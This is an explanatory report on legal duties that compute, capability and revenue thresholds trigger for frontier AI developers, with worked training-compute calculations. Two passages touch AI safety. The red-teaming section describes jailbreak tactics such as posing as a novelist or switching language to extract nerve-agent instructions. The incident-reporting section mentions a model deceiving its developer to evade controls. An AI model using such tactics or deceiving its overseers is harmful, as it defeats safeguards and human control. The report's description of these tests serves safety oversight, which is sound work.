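# Reporting, Safety-Testing and Red-Teaming Obligations Triggered by AI Capability Thresholds

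## What the obligations are and who imposes them

Governments in the United States, the European Union and South Korea impose duties on companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Such a company may have to tell a public authority that it is training a model, publish a description of the model's risks, test the model before release, or report accidents afterwards. Most AI developers are exempt, because the duties apply only when a model or its developer passes a threshold. The threshold may be the amount of computation used in training, the model's measured ability, or the size of the company. The oldest rule covered here, a US presidential order from October 2023, is no longer in force. Most of the others are in force, but the most ambitious American one is still a bill before Congress.

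### Why a few models, and why a threshold

The models at issue here are general-purpose, unlike a spam filter, which does one job and can at worst do it badly. A developer trains one of these models, usually called foundation models, at great expense on an enormous amount of data, and the same model then writes software, answers chemistry questions and drafts contracts. Even the developer finds it hard to list the model's abilities in advance, and some of them are useful to people who want to do harm.

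The clearest case so far comes from software security. In April 2026 the US company Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of vulnerabilities in the major operating systems on its own. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the White House then briefly explored a government review of the most capable systems before release. Before that, the administration had spent more than a year trying to remove AI rules.

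American lawmakers have focused their rules on catastrophes: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, serious crimes that a model commits with little human control and, in most of the bills, loss of the developer's control over a model. The bills that CSIS compared set the threshold at roughly 50 to 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage. The EU's list is longer and includes large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

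*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill, notes that experts disagree about how likely the risks from frontier AI are. It also finds that AI companies disclose little about key matters such as their safety practices and testing. These two findings largely explain why the rules rely on testing and reporting. Legislators could ban a model they knew was dangerous, but when they don't know and can't find out from public sources, they have reason to make the company investigate and tell them what it finds.

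A threshold determines which companies the obligations apply to. If a law simply required the testing of "dangerous models", someone would have to test models to find out which ones were dangerous. A threshold instead uses something easier to observe as a proxy for danger. A developer can estimate the computation in a training run before the run begins, so it knows early on whether the law will apply. The proxy can be wrong in both directions, since a model that takes a vast amount of computation may be harmless, while one below the threshold may be very good at breaking into computers. Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They recommend settling what a policy is for before choosing the number, and keeping a way to replace the measure itself if it stops working.

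A threshold based on measured capability tracks the danger more closely, but someone has to test a model to learn whether the testing duties apply. A threshold based on company revenue is easy to check and exempts small firms, but revenue has no direct connection with what a model can do. Several laws therefore combine a measure of computation with a measure of company size.

### The terms

Training a model means adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, to improve its outputs. Training compute is the total amount of arithmetic this takes, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Multiplying 1.5 by 2.25 is one FLOP. Laws set thresholds at figures such as 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. A chip performing a quadrillion (10^15) operations a second would take about 3,200 years to complete 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips running continuously at full speed would take about 116 days.

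FLOP is easily confused with FLOPS, operations per second, which measures how fast a computer runs, not how much training a model received. The CSIS comparison confuses the two when explaining the American thresholds. The distinction matters because a rule written in operations per second would regulate the machine regardless of its use.

"Frontier model" has an ordinary meaning and several legal ones. In ordinary use it means one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Bommasani and colleagues gave examples as of March 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, but such lists go out of date within months. The US state laws instead use a fixed threshold, covering foundation models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy group. QwQ-32B is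 a small model, with about 32 billion weights, and its training almost certainly took less than a tenth of that many operations. Bommasani and colleagues listed it as a frontier model, but it would not be one under California's statute. Models above the threshold, meanwhile, will still be frontier models under the law when they are no longer among the most capable.

Evaluators use capability evaluations to test what a model can do and estimate the harm it could cause or enable. For example, they might give a model the source code of fifty programs with known flaws, then count how many flaws it finds and how many it writes a working attack for.

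Red-teaming is structured adversarial testing, in which people or other software try to make a model fail or cause harm. The name comes from military exercises where a red team plays the enemy. A red-teamer who knows that a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a nerve agent might ask again while posing as a novelist, in another language, or through a series of harmless-looking questions. This kind of red-teaming tests how well a model's safeguards hold up, while capability evaluations measure what an attacker could get from the model without them. Companies use "red-teaming" for both, so a claim that a model "passed red-teaming" can mean very little without knowing what the testers tried.

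A safety framework is a developer's written account of the risks it tests for, its capability thresholds and what it does when a model crosses them. A framework might commit a company to delaying a model's release if the model can guide someone with ordinary biology training through making a known pathogen, until filters block such requests and the weights are better secured. The US state laws use the term "frontier AI framework" and CSIS uses "safety and security protocol" for much the same document.

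A company's framework covers all of its frontier models, while a transparency report covers a single model and is published when that model is released. The report summarises the model's abilities, tests and risks, and includes basic facts such as its release date and the languages it supports. A reader might learn that the model accepts images as well as text, that its developer forbids certain uses, and that an outside laboratory checked whether it helps with biological weapons.

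### Four kinds of duty

The duties fall at different points in a model's life, and a company can perform one of them perfectly while failing at another.

The simplest obligation is to tell the government that a model exists. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required companies to inform the federal government when they were training, or planning to train, the largest models. Some later rules instead require information about the company. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 call for large developers to keep up-to-date filings with state agencies on their ownership and business, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan explains that the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would have large developers register with a new official in the Commerce Department, who would keep a public registry.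 Officials can use a register of companies to contact a developer, but not to find out what it is currently training.

Lawmakers agree most on the duty to publish or file risk information. In all nine frameworks that CSIS compared, the developer writes a safety framework, publishes at least part of it, assesses the risks of its models and takes steps to reduce them. Publication can be partial because a full account of how a company stops its model from helping with a cyberattack would also show attackers how to get past those defences. The FRONTIER Act would therefore let developers redact their transparency reports to protect cybersecurity and public safety. It would also let them redact trade secrets, which is harder to check from outside because a reader cannot tell whether a redaction is prudent or hides something embarrassing.

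The rules differ on whether the developer, outside evaluators it hires, or a government agency tests a model before release. The EU AI Act requires developers to evaluate the models it treats as most risky, including through adversarial testing. The American state laws mostly encourage testing indirectly, by requiring a company to publish how it assesses catastrophic risk. California legislators added a duty to hire an outside evaluator to SB 53 in July 2025 but later removed it, and the final text requires developers only to disclose whether they used one. Government testing has so far depended on agreements with developers. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, evaluates models before release under agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

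The duty to report incidents continues once a model is in use, and it can also arise earlier, inside the company. A safety incident need not hurt anyone. Under the FRONTIER Act, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model would count. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls would also count, provided this happens outside a designed evaluation and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations is sensible because red-teamers provoke that kind of behaviour on purpose, and without the exception the companies that tested hardest would file the most incident reports.

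### From pledges to law

Most of these duties began as voluntary promises. In July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made commitments at the White House that included testing their systems internally and externally before release and reporting publicly on what those systems could and could not do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading AI companies, 20 of them by CSIS's count, agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks intolerable. CSIS suspects that the Seoul text is undemanding because of weeks of negotiation with its future signatories. Much of the binding law that followed turned such promises into obligations. CSIS observes that the US state bills that became law were modest ones that mirrored existing industry practice, while the heaviest proposals failed. Companies have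 also continued to make voluntary pledges. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed on safety standards that include independent audits. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) counts six companies and lists internal controls and board oversight among the terms.

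The table gives the main instruments as of December 2026.

| Instrument | Jurisdiction | Type of trigger | Status | Binding or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | United States (federal) | Training compute | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 | Binding until then |
| Executive Order 14409 | United States (federal) | Measured cyber capability, with a classified threshold | In force since June 2026 | Voluntary |
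| SB 53 | California | Training compute; company revenue for the heavier duties | Governor signed it in September 2025 | Binding |
| RAISE Act | New York | Training compute; company revenue for the heavier duties | Governor signed it in December 2025 | Binding |
| SB 315 | Illinois | Training compute; company revenue for the heavier duties | Legislature passed it in 2026; it awaited the governor's signature in June | Binding once law |
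| FRONTIER Act | United States (federal) | Training compute; revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Bill; in House committee as of September 2026 | Binding if Congress passes it |
| EU AI Act | European Union | Training compute, or direct designation of a model | Law since 2024 | Binding |
| AI Basic Act | South Korea | Training compute | In force since January 2026 | Binding |

Two of the American entries, SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, could mislead without dates. The congressional summary of the FRONTIER Act, from July 2026, lists SB 315 among the state "statutes" whose field the bill would take over, but a month earlier the Future of Privacy Forum had described SB 315 as unsigned. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced it on 23 July, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).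 Two months later, the *FRONTIER Act* page on LegiScan, which tracks legislation, showed it pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

The text of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, supports the label "voluntary". It provides for developers to offer the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them, and it rules out reading that section as authority for mandatory licensing. However, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes what the administration has built as a "de facto" licensing system whose framework was still unpublished in October. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) adds that the order contains no public definition of the models it covers, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the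 threshold and decides which models have crossed it. Outsiders therefore cannot work out from the published text which models the order covers, as they can for the thresholds in the table that use a published number.

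## Choosing what brings a developer under the obligations

A legislature that wants to bind the developers of dangerous models has to choose what to measure. The scoping chapter of the California report groups the possible measures by whether they describe the developer (head count, revenue), the resources used to build the model (training compute, money), the model itself (such as its score on a test of finding software flaws) or its effect on the world (how many people use it). Bommasani and colleagues would choose between them according to the law's purpose. For example, legislators might use revenue if they want to spare start-ups, or test results if they fear misuse.

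To narrow the choice of trigger, Bommasani and colleagues ask when each quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether an outsider can check it. They cite as a warning an earlier AI rule in New York that let each company decide whether the rule applied to it. Few companies then showed any sign of complying. A good trigger should also follow risk closely, be hard to dodge and catch few developers by mistake.

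California wrote several of these tests into law. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to its definitions every year, starting by January 2027. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the statute, the department must consider whether developers can know early that the law covers them, whether coverage is simple to determine, and whether anyone other than the developer can verify it.

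### Training compute

Few other triggers can apply as early as a training compute threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate that computing alone would cost about $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run and $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run, assuming a chip rental price they call rather optimistic. Because developers work out the size of such expensive runs beforehand, a law can impose duties that apply during training, such as protecting the weights from theft. A test of the finished model would come too late to trigger those duties.

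Outsiders can sometimes check how much compute a developer used. A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can confirm the total without seeing the model's design or training data. Heim and Koessler consider this a major advantage. It helps much less when a developer owns its data centres, because no one else then sees how much compute it used.

The weak point of using compute as a trigger is its connection with risk. Heim and Koessler describe a chain in which more compute lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to mean greater ability, and greater ability tends to mean more potential for harm. They concede that all three links are loose and call compute a "very crude proxy". The connection weakens with each link. If each had a correlation of 0.8, with independent errors, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.5.

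Heim and Koessler propose using compute as an initial filter to pick out models worth a closer look. They argue that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and more reversible the duties it triggers should be. Crossing a compute threshold might oblige a developer to notify the government and test the model, but whether the developer must then restrict the model should depend on the test results. Heim and Koessler compare this with the US Environmental Protection Agency, which checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before it starts a full ecological risk assessment. Bommasani and colleagues largely agree that if legislators use compute thresholds at all, they should use them for screening, and never alone.

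Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, makes the main case against compute thresholds in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She calls the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". No government had explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number, and it is hard to see how one could have, because researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Some harms, such as toxic text and the leaking of private data, appear in models far below either threshold. Small models also keep overtaking large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5% as many weights.

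That last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because it counts parameters, and a small model trained on a lot of text can use more compute than a large one trained on little. Hooker's point about what happens outside training is harder to answer. A developer can make a finished model more capable by letting it work longer on each question, which training compute does not measure. Heim and Koessler themselves cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute, a range that includes the tenfold difference between the EU and American thresholds.

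Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker misjudges what the thresholds are for. If crossing a threshold only triggers notification and testing, the developer of a harmless model spends some time and money before the tests clear it. This is a good answer for harmless models, but it doesn't address dangerous models that fall below the threshold, for which the rules require no further check. California's governor made the same complaint in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, the state's earlier AI safety bill. CSIS quotes his warning that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered.

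CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5. About fifteen more were between 10^25 and 10^26. Mythos, the vulnerability-finding model that had alarmed the White House a month earlier, was not among the three. Its training may have used less compute, in which case the American threshold would not cover the model that changed the administration's mind. Or it may have used more and Epoch AI had no way of knowing, in which case outsiders cannot verify compute nearly as well as defenders of compute thresholds hope.

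The count also weakens an older defence of compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was current, argued that the most advanced language models had consistently been the ones trained with the most compute, so new dangers would probably appear in those models first. That was a fair description at the time, but Grok 3 and GPT-4.5 both date from early 2025, and newer models have long since passed them.

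A developer might deliberately use less compute to stay below the threshold. *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, from the policy writer Dean Ball's newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that thresholds give developers one more reason to use less compute. That is true, but a company facing a $70 million computing bill already has a strong reason to economise, and avoiding a transparency report adds little to it. Heim and Koessler note that with any given training method, less compute generally means a weaker model, so a developer that avoids the threshold this way generally gives up some capability.

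Distillation is a more serious loophole. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one and get much of its ability with a fraction of the compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation among the ways to obtain comparable abilities while staying below a threshold. The law at least already covers a developer that also trained the large model, but one that used someone else's large model may never come near the threshold.

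Compute thresholds will cover more models by mistake over time. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2028. Most of these models will be ordinary products by then.

### Measured capability

A trigger based on a model's capabilities tracks the risk of misuse most closely, but it takes effect late. Although developers can test a model partway through training, they can be sure of its capabilities only after training ends. By then it is too late to regulate how they choose the training data or protect the weights during the run.

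Researchers disagree about whether capability or compute is easier for outsiders to verify. Bommasani and colleagues favor capability, because an outside laboratory can repeat a developer's tests, whereas checking compute may mean monitoring the developer's machines. Heim and Koessler favor compute, because testing a model may require access to sensitive details about it. Which view is right depends on whether the model has been released. Once it is on sale, anyone with an account can rerun many of the tests, but before release, when most of the duties apply, outsiders depend on the developer for access.

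Capability scores are also easier to fake than compute figures. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer might adjust its model's score on a particular benchmark (a standard set of test questions) without much changing what the model can do. A capability trigger also covers useful models along with dangerous ones, since defenders who want to repair flaws need the same skill at finding them as attackers do.

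Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds based on test results "promising" but ask which tests are trustworthy enough to determine legal obligations. They suggest that companies' own safety frameworks, which already contain capability thresholds, could develop into an industry consensus. So far only Executive Order 14409 relies on measured capability alone, and because its standard is classified, a developer cannot know in advance whether its next model will meet it.

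### Revenue, spending and users

Revenue is the easiest trigger to apply. A company knows last year's figure before it trains anything, and auditors have often checked it. A law can count affiliates' revenue, as the American state laws do, so that a company can't hide revenue in subsidiaries. Revenue measures a company's ability to pay for compliance, but it is a poor guide to danger, and Bommasani and colleagues caution against customary measures of company size for that reason. The Chinese company DeepSeek was small when it produced a highly influential model, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are relatively small by head count. A size test used alone would also cover huge firms from other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

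A company's spending on AI is a better trigger. SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP to train and cost at least $100 million in compute. Michigan's H.B. 4668, which is still far from passage, combines $5 million spent on computing for one model with $100 million spent on all the developer's models over twelve months. CSIS interprets this combination as an attempt to cover DeepSeek's R1, which reputedly cost only $6 million. That figure excludes hundreds of earlier experiments, which the twelve-month total would count. But the developer's own books are usually the only record of such spending, and few outsiders can see them.

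The number of users a model has partly indicates how much damage an ordinary failure would do. The EU already uses this kind of trigger for online platforms, which take on extra duties once they have at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. But an AI developer can't count a model's users until after release, and the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, may never know the number. User counts also miss the catastrophes that American lawmakers have in mind, because a single user could plan an attack and a model could be stolen before release, when it has no users. Heim and Koessler suggest combining user numbers with compute, which would at least identify the most widely used of the large models.

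### Regulating companies or models

Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan took the argument about company size further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They propose attaching the duties to large frontier AI companies instead of individual models, with a trigger such as a company's total spending on AI research and development.

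There are good arguments for a company-level trigger. Much of what these laws require, such as guarding weights, investigating accidents and protecting whistleblowers, is done across a company rather than separately for each model. Some of the risk also arises before there is a product to regulate. SB 53, for example, makes large developers assess the danger of using their own models internally. A company-level trigger also doesn't have to change every time engineers find a way to get more out of less compute. Ball had earlier written, in Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, that compute thresholds were fine for the "contingent and transitory need" of getting four big companies to talk to the government. If that is the purpose, a law could describe the companies instead of setting a compute threshold.

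Any trigger that depends on company size can miss a small firm with a dangerous model, an objection Bommasani and colleagues illustrate with DeepSeek. But their warning is about customary measures "that do not consider the specifics of the AI industry". A trigger based on AI spending does reflect those specifics, so they are less at odds with it than they seem. A company-level trigger still can't show a regulator which of a company's models to examine. The law also needs a test for individual models, and a company that trains dozens a year will need to know which ones require a report.

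No American statute has adopted the company approach outright. The state laws use compute to decide which developers are covered and revenue to decide how much they must do. The FRONTIER Act would add AI spending to the second test but keep compute as the first, so a company could spend $50 billion on AI and have no obligations under the bill if it kept every model below 10^26 operations.

### The definitions side by side

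| Instrument | Who comes in | Who bears the heavier duties | Exceptions and other routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, or above 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | No separate tier | Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report |
| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Developers of models that the National Security Agency finds above a classified level of cyber capability | No separate tier | None published |
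| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, from about 10^23 FLOP | Developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10^25 FLOP | Developers can contest the presumption; the EU can designate models below the line |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | Those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting affiliates | No exemption for universities |
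| RAISE Act (New York) | Same as California | Same as California | Covers only models with a link to New York; exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same as California | Same as California | Safety framework and audit duties start a year after the rest |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) | Developers of models above 10^26 operations | "Large": over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending. "Very large": more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion | The regulator can raise these figures but not lower them |

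The Biden order's threshold for biological models is a thousand times lower than its general one. Models that work on gene or protein sequences are usually far smaller than chatbots, so the general threshold of 10^26 operations would not have covered any of them. None of the later American laws kept the lower threshold.

The EU has the most flexible definition. Above 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk, meaning the potential for large-scale harm, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. Below that line, the EU can still designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII, which Bommasani and colleagues list as the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the cost, time or energy of training, results on capability tests, and reach in the EU market, for which 10,000 registered business users is one marker. A scientific panel can also alert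 the regulator to a model that falls outside the numerical criteria. Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* observes that this might catch a developer that uses distillation to get under 10^25. Because the definition is flexible, a developer below the line can't be certain it will stay outside the higher tier.

California considered something similar but dropped it. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written just before the final vote, amendments removed the Attorney General's power to adjust by regulation which developers the bill covered. They also raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The only remaining mechanism is the Department of Technology's yearly advice, which has no effect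 until the legislature acts on it.

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, a developer with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, even if it has no revenue. Developers above a revenue threshold must also write a safety framework and publish summaries of risk assessments. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* divide the duties in the same way. CSIS describes SB 53 too narrowly, as covering only developers with at least $500 million in revenue, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* describes the Illinois law in similar terms.

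The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have moved towards this design. The Future of Privacy Forum noted that their earlier discussion draft excluded every developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The text dated 22 July 2026 sets no minimum revenue for the lowest tier. The higher tiers require both revenue and spending, so a laboratory that has sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier even if it had raised billions from investors and spent them on training.

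### Two developers compared

Two hypothetical developers offer their models in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. One is a rich company with $40 billion in annual revenue. It has spent $12 billion on AI over three years, and its largest model took 5×10^25 FLOP to train. The other is a start-up that earned $30 million last year and $60 million over the past three years. It has spent $400 million on AI and trained a model with 2×10^26 FLOP.

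The EU AI Act presumes that both models pose systemic risk, because one is at five times the threshold and the other at twenty times. Both developers must notify the European Commission, evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The start-up's low revenue does not exempt it from the presumption.

In the United States the result is lopsided. The rich company's model is below 10^26, so SB 53 does not apply to it, however well the model breaks into computers. The start-up has to comply with the lighter duties, and it has had to since 1 January 2026, the effective date given in DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). (CSIS puts the start a year later.)

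New York and Illinois will add little to this at first. New York's RAISE Act, in the State Senate's current version, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on the same day as New York's, but its framework and audit duties do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Both laws will cover the start-up but not the rich company. The start-up may face little risk in New York, because the Act's civil penalties for missing reports and false statements apply only to large frontier developers.

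Executive Order 14110 would have required the start-up, but not the rich company, to notify the federal government. If the rich company had trained its model mainly on biological sequences, it would also have had to notify the government, because its training compute would have been 500 times the order's lower threshold for such models. The FRONTIER Act, if Congress passes it, would put the start-up in its lowest tier. If the start-up spent another $600 million on AI within the bill's three-year window, it would become a "large" developer under federal law while its revenue was still far below the states' $500 million threshold. The rich company exceeds both financial thresholds for a "very large" developer but would have no obligations under the bill, which covers only companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

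Now suppose the rich company begins a training run of 1.5×10^26 FLOP. Under SB 53 it becomes a large frontier developer as soon as training starts, and it must publish a safety framework that covers the new model. The framework doesn't have to cover the company's old model, which used 5×10^25 FLOP, even if that model turns out to be better at hacking.

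## Calculating whether a model crosses a compute threshold

A developer can estimate training compute either from the size of the model and its training data or from the chips used and how long they ran. The arithmetic is simple, and a rough estimate is enough for most models because they are far from any threshold. For a model near a threshold, whether it crosses can depend on which operations the law counts.

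### Two ways to estimate

The method based on the model uses this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the word fragments into which developers split text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per weight for each training token. Predicting the token takes two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2×10^11) × (3×10^13) = 3.6×10^25 FLOP.

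Many large models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their weights for each token, so the formula should count only their active parameters. If the model above had a trillion parameters, of which 200 billion were active, a developer that used the total would get 1.8×10^26 and wrongly conclude that California's SB 53 covered it.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply both methods to eight small, unnamed models. The guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. One model was trained 164 times on the same 61 billion tokens, and the Commission counts that as 10 trillion tokens because each pass takes as much compute as the first.

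The formula leaves out the compute used for attention, the step in which a model compares each token with earlier ones. This compute is a small share of the total for short texts but not for very long ones. The paper the Commission cites for the formula (Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) leaves it out only when the width of the model's layers is well above a twelfth of the text's length in tokens. In its footnote, the Commission instead compares the text's length with the total number of parameters, a test that practically every language model passes.

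The hardware method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the running time in seconds. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve, which is below 100% because they spend part of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 35% utilisation, 50,000 chips with a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second, the Commission's figure for Nvidia's H100, together perform 1.73×10^19 operations per second. They would need about 67 days to reach 10^26 operations and 24 days to finish the 3.6×10^25 run.

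Utilisation is the easiest of these numbers to get wrong. The Commission assumed 50% for the two models it estimated this way. At 35%, its estimate for the larger one would fall from 6.5×10^23 to about 4.6×10^23. An estimate can also use the wrong peak speed, because an H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, and the Commission counts every operation the same, whatever its precision.

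The Commission accepts any method that is accurate, in the developer's best judgement, to within 30% of the reported figure. If a developer honestly estimates 9×10^24, the true figure could therefore be as high as 1.17×10^25, which is above the EU threshold. SB 53 specifies neither a method nor a margin of error.

### A model that crosses the threshold late

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" by the developer. Fine-tuning is further training on a narrower set of data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and the developer adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely.

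Suppose the developer of the 200-billion-parameter model adds 5×10^25 operations of reinforcement learning and releases the model. Some months later, the developer uses another 2×10^25 operations to update it.

| Stage | Operations added | Running total | EU threshold (10^25) | SB 53 threshold (10^26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original training run | 3.6×10^25 | 3.6×10^25 | Above | Below |
| Reinforcement learning | 5×10^25 | 8.6×10^25 | Above | Below |
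| Later update | 2×10^25 | 1.06×10^26 | Above | Above |

The first release needs no transparency report in California. The update uses only a fifth of the threshold amount of compute, but it makes the new version a frontier model, so the developer must publish a report by the time it releases that version. The old version stays below the threshold even if customers keep using it.

The developer's status depends partly on its plans, because SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has started training a frontier model and has used, or "intends to use", enough computing power. If the company planned all three stages from the outset, it was arguably a frontier developer from the first day of training, but if it thought of the update later, it became one when the update began. Outsiders would struggle to tell when the company planned the update.

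The final total is 6% above the threshold, well within the error of either method, so a slightly lower estimate of utilisation would put the model below it. *California SB 53*, a guide by the law firm Nelson Mullins, advises companies to catalogue every foundation model they train or modify and estimate its cumulative compute. A company that did this would know before the update how close its model was to the threshold.

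The original run alone used more than three times the EU threshold, so no such difficulty arises there. The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main training run starts and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep tracking the total. It also treats anything the original developer later does to a model as further development of the same model, so the reinforcement learning and the update add to the total without creating a new model.

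### Synthetic data, merged models and discarded runs

The AI Act's recital on cumulative compute covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". As a general rule, the Commission asks developers to count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities.

The total includes the compute used to generate synthetic data, meaning training text that a model wrote. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it has to count the generation of all 100. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, and training on it takes six. If the samples are equally long and the same model is used to generate them and then trained on them, generation takes 200 units of compute and training takes 60. A developer that applied the standard formula only to the data it kept would report less than a quarter of the true total.

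The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This is reasonable for someone who collects the data from the web, but it gives a developer near the threshold a reason to publish its own synthetic data. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data. A developer could argue that preparing data comes before the "original training run" and so is not part of it, though this would be harder to argue about the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning.

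Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. The Commission adds up the compute used to train the merged models. Combining two separately trained models of 6×10^24 FLOP each would therefore produce a model that would count as 1.2×10^25 FLOP, above the EU threshold even though neither original was. SB 53 has no rule on merging, and it is unclear whether its phrase "other material modifications" includes the compute used to train the second model.

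In the EU, compute spent on failed experiments doesn't count toward the threshold if the experiments helped only by teaching the engineers something. The Commission also excludes compute used for evaluations and red-teaming, so thorough testing can't push a model over the threshold. It excludes the training of auxiliary models too, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning. This exclusion is harder to justify under the Commission's own general rule, because a good reward model contributes to what the main model can do.

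### The distillation problem

In distillation, developers train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. The Commission does not require them to count the compute used to train the teacher. But if they train the student on unpublished text that the teacher generated, the rule on synthetic data requires them to count the compute used to generate that text.

Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model in the example (counting active parameters) is used as a teacher, generating 5 trillion tokens to train a student model with 20 billion parameters. Generating the tokens takes 2×10^24 operations, and training the student on them takes 6×10^23. The student's total is 2.6×10^24, about a quarter of the EU threshold and a fortieth of the teacher's compute. If the student's developer bought the text from another company, it may not know the teacher's size, in which case it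 can't calculate the compute used to generate the text, which is the larger part of the student's total.

The guidelines are ambiguous when the same company makes both models. The annex excludes the teacher's compute, but the main text treats a developer's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle and mentions distillation among the techniques that make models hard to separate. DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) takes this to mean that smaller or more efficient variants of a covered model remain covered. That would close much of the loophole for a company that distils its own model, but not for one that distils someone else's.

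SB 53 does not address distillation. A company that trains a teacher above 10^26 is still a frontier developer, even if it releases only a small student. If its revenue is high enough, it must also assess the risks of using the teacher internally. *California Enacted AI Bills. Now Officials Must Define Them* (Curl, 2025) therefore overstates the gap when it warns that a developer could bypass the law this way. However, the developer would not have to publish a transparency report for the student, the model that customers use, and reporting safety incidents that involve the student would be voluntary.

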